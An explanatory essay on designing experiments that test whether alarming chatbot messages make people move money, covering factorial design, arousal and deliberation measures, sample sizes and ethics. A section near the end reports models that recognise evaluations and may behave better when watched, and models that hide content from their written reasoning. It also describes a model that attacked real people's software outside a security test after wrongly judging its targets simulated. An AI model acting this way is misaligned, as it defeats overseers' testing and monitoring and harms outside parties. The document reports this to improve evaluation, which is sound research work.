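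Crossing the three factors produces eight groups. Every participant contributes to the comparison for each factor, so one experiment can replace three separate ones.

The alarming message still differs from the calm one in more than alarm, because it also gives an order and describes the same pound as a loss. Fresh and Shin (2026) explain in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* that randomizing an opening message shows the effect of that message, but not of a single feature such as its tone, because each message combines several features. Researchers could reduce the problem by writing perhaps 20 pairs of messages that vary in other ways, with orders in some alarming versions and polite requests in others. They could also add an excited version ("Great news!") to learn whether any effect comes from arousal or from fear in particular. Adding this third tone would require 50% more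 participants.

### Which comparison tests which link

| Link | Comparison | What to measure | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The message raises arousal | Alarming or calm message | Arousal just before the decision | Equal arousal after both |
| Arousal reduces deliberation | Alarming or calm message, no time limit | Use of the terms, response to good and poor reasons | Alarmed people check as much or more |
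| Less deliberation raises compliance | Time limit or none, calm message | Money moved | Hurried people switch no more often |
| All three together | Alarming or calm message, no time limit | Money moved | No difference big enough to matter |

The second comparison is the least direct, because researchers can randomize the message but not the arousal. An order might make people less likely to read the terms even if it doesn't agitate them. If the pairs of messages that raise arousal most also reduce checking most, arousal is a more likely explanation, but those pairs may have something else in common.

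Combining alarm with the time limit also helps test whether alarm increases switching by reducing deliberation. Suppose 20 per cent of people switch after the calm message with no limit, and either alarm or the limit alone raises this to 25 per cent. If alarm works by reducing deliberation, it should add little when the limit has already done so, and about 25 per cent should switch with both. If 30 per cent switch, alarm probably has some other effect, such as making the lost pound seem more important.

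### Measuring arousal

The simplest way to measure arousal is to ask people how activated they feel and, separately, how pleasant the feeling is. Many earlier experiments asked only after the decision, when people may already have calmed down or become upset about their choice. But putting a feeling into words can change it, so asking beforehand may affect the decision, and the question may also reveal what the study is about.

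One solution is to ask only a random quarter of participants to rate their arousal just before they decide. With 8,800 participants, that gives 1,100 ratings for each tone, enough to detect a difference of about 0.12 standard deviations. If the people who were asked switch as often as the others, the question probably didn't affect their decisions.

Bodily measures don't depend on what people are willing to report. Skin conductance rises within seconds of a surprise or a threat, because sweat helps skin conduct electricity. But it also rises when people are delighted, concentrate on arithmetic or move their hands, so a rise doesn't show that someone is afraid. Heart rate has similar problems, and typing alone can change it.

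Sensors are also impractical for thousands of people taking part at home. A laboratory could fit them to 200 volunteers and check whether messages that people rate as alarming also raise skin conductance. A sample that size would reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, and wearing electrodes may make people tense before they read anything.

### Measuring deliberation

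The website can record whether people open the terms, scroll as far as the fee and use a calculator to compare the accounts. The study has to give participants something real to check. Akbulut and colleagues prevented participants from leaving the browser window so that nobody would discover that the charities were invented. This also prevented them from looking the charities up, which is one of the most natural ways to deliberate about an unfamiliar charity.

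People can open a page without thinking about it, so a second measure is how much the quality of a reason affects their decisions. Half the participants could see an extra sentence with a good reason, "The university guarantees every payment", and half a poor one of the same length, "The account page looks brighter". Both sentences would be true for everyone. If the good reason raises switching by ten points among calm people but by only five among alarmed people, alarm has probably reduced scrutiny. Researchers can add this fourth factor without recruiting more people by splitting each of the eight groups evenly between the two sentences.

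Response time is easy to record, but on its own it is an unreliable measure of how carefully people think. Asif and colleagues recorded it alongside people's decisions, confidence and trust. Someone who takes 90 seconds may have compared the accounts, been distracted or kept rereading one worrying sentence, while someone who takes 15 may be a fast reader with experience of savings accounts. Alarm could also make people click sooner after an equally careful comparison, and in the groups with a time limit, the experimenter largely determines how long people take. Response time is more useful together with a record of what was on the screen.

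### A costly action and a chance to reverse it

The main outcome is whether people move their money. To do so, they must fill in a two-minute form for no extra pay, and they can end up with less than if they had done nothing. Clicking "I'm interested" requires no such effort or risk, and could reflect politeness or curiosity.

Three days later, everyone receives a plainly worded email that shows their balance, explains the terms of both accounts, including any fee, and lets them undo their choice for free. Suppose 25 of every 100 alarmed people switched, and 20 of every 100 calm people. If eight of the 25 then switch back but only three of the 20 do, both groups end with 17, and alarm would have increased compliance only until people had time to reconsider. The account records show whether each person reversed the decision, whereas many people would ignore a survey about regret.

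AI experiments can include follow-ups. In their 2025 study of political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after a month and found that 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. But they measured changes in opinion, and a person may regret a transfer while still believing the argument for it. Asif and colleagues followed people up after 24 hours and a week, and reported that emotional framing still had more influence than neutral responses. However, they also showed participants other people's accounts of their decisions, which could have affected the later scores.

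### How many people the experiment needs

Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect if it exists (the study's power), and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if it doesn't. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two compliance rates, 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. The first bracket squared is about 7.85. To detect 25 per cent compliance against 20 per cent:

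n = 7.85 × (0.1875 + 0.16) / 0.05² = about 1,090

Testing whether alarm has a different effect with a time limit than without one takes more people, because the researchers have to compare two differences, and chance affects all four rates. To detect a gap of five points between two such effects, the number in each of the four cells is:

n = 7.85 × (0.1875 + 0.16 + 0.1875 + 0.16) / 0.05² = about 2,200

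That makes 8,800 people, or 1,100 in each of the eight groups. This is also enough to test whether alarm affects good and bad offers differently, but testing whether that difference depends on the time limit would take about 35,000 people.

The required sample size also depends on how many people comply without any alarm. If half do, detecting a rise to 55 per cent takes about 1,560 people per group. A pilot study should estimate this rate before researchers set the sample size.

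With 100 people per group, a real rise in compliance from 20 to 25 per cent would reach statistical significance only about 14 per cent of the time, when chance had stretched the gap to at least around 12 points, more than double the true effect. A null result from a small study is therefore weak evidence that arousal has no effect, and a significant result probably overstates the effect. Researchers can get more data from a small sample by showing each person several messages, as Asif and colleagues did with 12 tasks each, but people may get used to the alarming messages or work out what is being studied.

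Paying 8,800 participants up to £14 each could cost £123,000. The researchers could instead announce that they will pay only a randomly chosen tenth of participants, which would cut the cost to about £12,000. But the £1 gain from a good switch would then be worth only 10p on average, and people might not bother to read the terms.

### Analysing the results

Before collecting data, researchers should publish their main outcome, sample size, rules for removing duplicate or automated entries, and planned tests. They should then analyze all participants in the groups they were assigned to (intention-to-treat analysis), because dropping people who missed the time limit, closed the chat or never felt alarmed could create a false effect.

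Suppose that, compared with the calm message, the alarming one raises switching by two percentage points and the share of readers who are alarmed by 40 percentage points. If the message affects switching only through alarm, dividing 2 by 0.4 gives a rise of five points among the people it alarmed. But we can't assume in this experiment that alarm is the only way the message affects switching.

Researchers should report discrimination (d′) and response bias (c) separately, because percentages alone can mislead. Suppose calm people accept 30 per cent of good offers and 10 per cent of bad ones, while alarmed people accept 40 per cent and 15.6 per cent. Both groups distinguish good offers from bad equally well (d′ is 0.76), but alarmed people are readier to say yes, so c falls from 0.90 to 0.63. The gap between the acceptance rates still grows from 20 points to 24.4, which could be mistaken for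 better judgement. With 8,800 participants, the margin of error for a change in d′ would be about 0.12 at these rates.

Each person sees only one offer, so this d′ describes a group. If alarm makes some people very trusting and others very suspicious, the group's d′ can fall even though nobody has become worse at judging offers. Giving each person many offers would solve that problem, but the alarm would probably wear off.

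To limit false positives, the researchers could name three main tests: the effect of alarm on c, its effect on d′, and whether its effect on switching depends on the time limit. A simple correction divides the 5 per cent significance threshold by three, which raises the sample needed for the time-limit test from about 2,200 to about 2,900 people per cell, or 11,600 in total. Other analyses, such as differences by age, should be treated as exploratory until a later study confirms them.

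An equivalence test can show that any effect of alarm is too small to matter, which a non-significant result alone can't show. Researchers must decide in advance how large an effect would matter. If they choose five points, for example, they calculate a 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference in compliance. If the whole interval lies between −5 and 5, they can rule out an effect of five points or more in either direction.

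For example, if 21 per cent of 1,100 alarmed people switch and 20 per cent of 1,100 calm people do, the interval runs from −1.8 to 3.8 points, which is inside the limits. With 100 people per group and the same percentages, it runs from −8.4 to 10.4 points, which is too wide for the researchers to learn much.

If alarm has no effect, a study with about 1,100 people per group has an 80 per cent chance of passing this test. Five points may be too generous a limit for a company with a million customers, because an effect that size would mean 50,000 extra transfers. Ruling out an effect of two points would take about 6,850 people per group. The full sample of 8,800 could rule out an average effect of about 2.5 points.

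### When the chatbot adapts

Fixed messages make the experiment clean, but a real chatbot responds to what people write. Fresh and Shin give the example of a therapist and an internet troll who are randomly assigned to the same rude chatbot. The therapist calms it down, while the troll insults it and the conversation escalates. They were assigned the same treatment but had very different conversations, partly because of who they are.

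Researchers can randomize the instructions they give a chatbot to learn what would happen if a company deployed one version instead of another. This doesn't show which messages caused any difference in compliance. Correlations like those Akbulut and colleagues reported don't show this either, because a user's objections may have prompted the chatbot's alarming messages.

Fresh and Shin suggest moving the randomization inside the conversation. After the savings customer writes that she is happy with her bank, the system could draft a calm reply and an alarming one with the same facts, then choose one at random. It would do the same at her next message. Because the choice is random, her personality can't affect which draft she receives, even if it influences what both drafts say.

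This method estimates the effect of a reply only at the points where the system randomized, and only among people who were still chatting. An early alarming reply may drive some users away and change what the others write, which alters the conversation in which later replies appear. Fresh and Shin also point out that the same expression of understanding may seem sincere after a respectful exchange but patronizing after a series of dismissals.

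One alarming reply among many may also have a very small effect. If it raises switching from 20 to 21 per cent, a study would need about 51,000 people to detect the increase. Randomizing five replies per conversation would reduce that to about 10,000, but only if each alarming reply adds the same amount regardless of what came before.

Researchers can reduce some of these problems by giving the chatbot less freedom. They could limit it to a fixed set of replies that people have checked for tone and accuracy. They could also fix the number of exchanges, as in *AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of warnings about manipulative chatbots in which everyone completed one conversation of 15 turns and another of 13. Otherwise, people who argue may have longer chats and see more alarming replies. The model should also stay the same throughout the study and retain nothing from earlier participants' chats,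 so that everyone talks to the same chatbot.

Asking people for their views after every message would show when they change their minds. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) did this in conversations of up to ten messages from each side. But rating the offer ten times may make a person think about it more than she otherwise would, which is a serious drawback in a study of deliberation.

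### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with the public. This matters when the model writes its own replies, especially if researchers want to know how often it would alarm customers without being told to. It doesn't matter if people have written or checked every message in advance.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, reports that in 96 per cent of the episodes of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

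A model may suspect it is being tested without acting on that suspicion, and there is little evidence on what models then do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, which examined the model's internal states as well as its words. Awareness of a test appeared to shape a choice in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models. However, cheema objects that Anthropic published almost nothing about how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test.

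Testers can't rely on a model's written reasoning to show whether it suspects a test. AISI found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. It also found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Such a model could presumably also suspect a test without mentioning it. Outside researchers often can't see the reasoning at all, and *Propensity Inference* (2026) had to restrict its analysis of test awareness to models whose reasoning was available.

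Another approach is to examine a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on this activity in six models. In every model, the best classifier scored above 0.7 at separating test prompts from ordinary ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that the models' internal activity differs between the two kinds of prompt, but it doesn't show that the difference affects their behaviour.

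A practical check for the savings experiment is to run the same customer conversations with and without signs of a test, such as a mention of a research platform. If the model invents deadlines in 4 per cent of its replies with those signs and 12 per cent without them, the lower figure is a poor guide to what customers will see. If the two rates match, the test is more believable, although the model may have treated both versions as tests. People who don't know which instructions the model received should also rate how alarming its replies are, because a model that treats the conversation as a test might only partly follow an instruction to frighten customers. The experiment would then compare two fairly calm chatbots.

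The researchers should also not tell the model that it is in an experiment. The prompt in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* told the persuading model that it was helping with an experiment and that the user had signed a waiver accepting possible deception. A model told this may lie more freely than it would to a bank's customers.

Bad behaviour in a test still deserves attention even if the model believed the people involved were simulated. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people outside an AISI security test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found in repeated simulations that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. The paper advises evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure anyway.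 By the same reasoning, a chatbot that invents a deadline for a customer it believes is simulated might also mistake a real customer for a simulated one and do the same.

### Limits on frightening people

The most realistic experiment would convince people they were about to lose their savings, and no ethics committee should allow it. Akbulut and colleagues write that inducing real harm in an experiment is indefensible. A committee chaired by independent academics supervised their studies. The studies ended with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to confirm that participants understood what had been made up.

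The stakes in the savings experiment are low, since the worst possible result is £11 instead of £13, and the researchers can raise everybody's payment to £14 at the end. They can't promise this in advance, because participants would then have no reason to choose carefully. Participants should be able to leave at any time with their £10, and the messages should not mention their health, family or real bank accounts. The researchers have to leave some people unaware of the hidden fee for three days, because explaining it sooner would spoil the follow-up.

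Low stakes limit what the results can show. A threatened loss of £1 may make people only mildly uneasy, and mild unease may affect compliance differently from the panic of someone who believes a thief is emptying her account. If the treatment check finds that arousal rose by only 0.2 standard deviations, an equivalence test can rule out only a large effect of mild alarm. Screening out people with severe anxiety protects them, but alarming messages may affect them most.

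Consent is another difficulty, because warning people that some messages may be alarming or misleading lets them decide whether to take part but also puts them on guard. They may then refuse more offers, both good and bad. One compromise is to recruit from a panel whose members agreed months earlier to join occasional studies involving harmless deception. The warning will have faded by the time they see the chatbot, although people who join such a panel may be unusually relaxed about being fooled.

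A bank could run a more realistic study without deceiving anyone. If it has to tell customers that a good savings rate is about to expire, it could send half of them a calm message and the other half a more alarming one, both accurate. The customers' own money would be at stake, and the bank could see who moved it and who later moved it back. But the bank couldn't ethically include bad offers, so the study would measure compliance without showing whether alarm made customers worse at telling good offers from bad. The bank would also need to obtain consent, and it would probably learn little about how customers felt when they opened the message.
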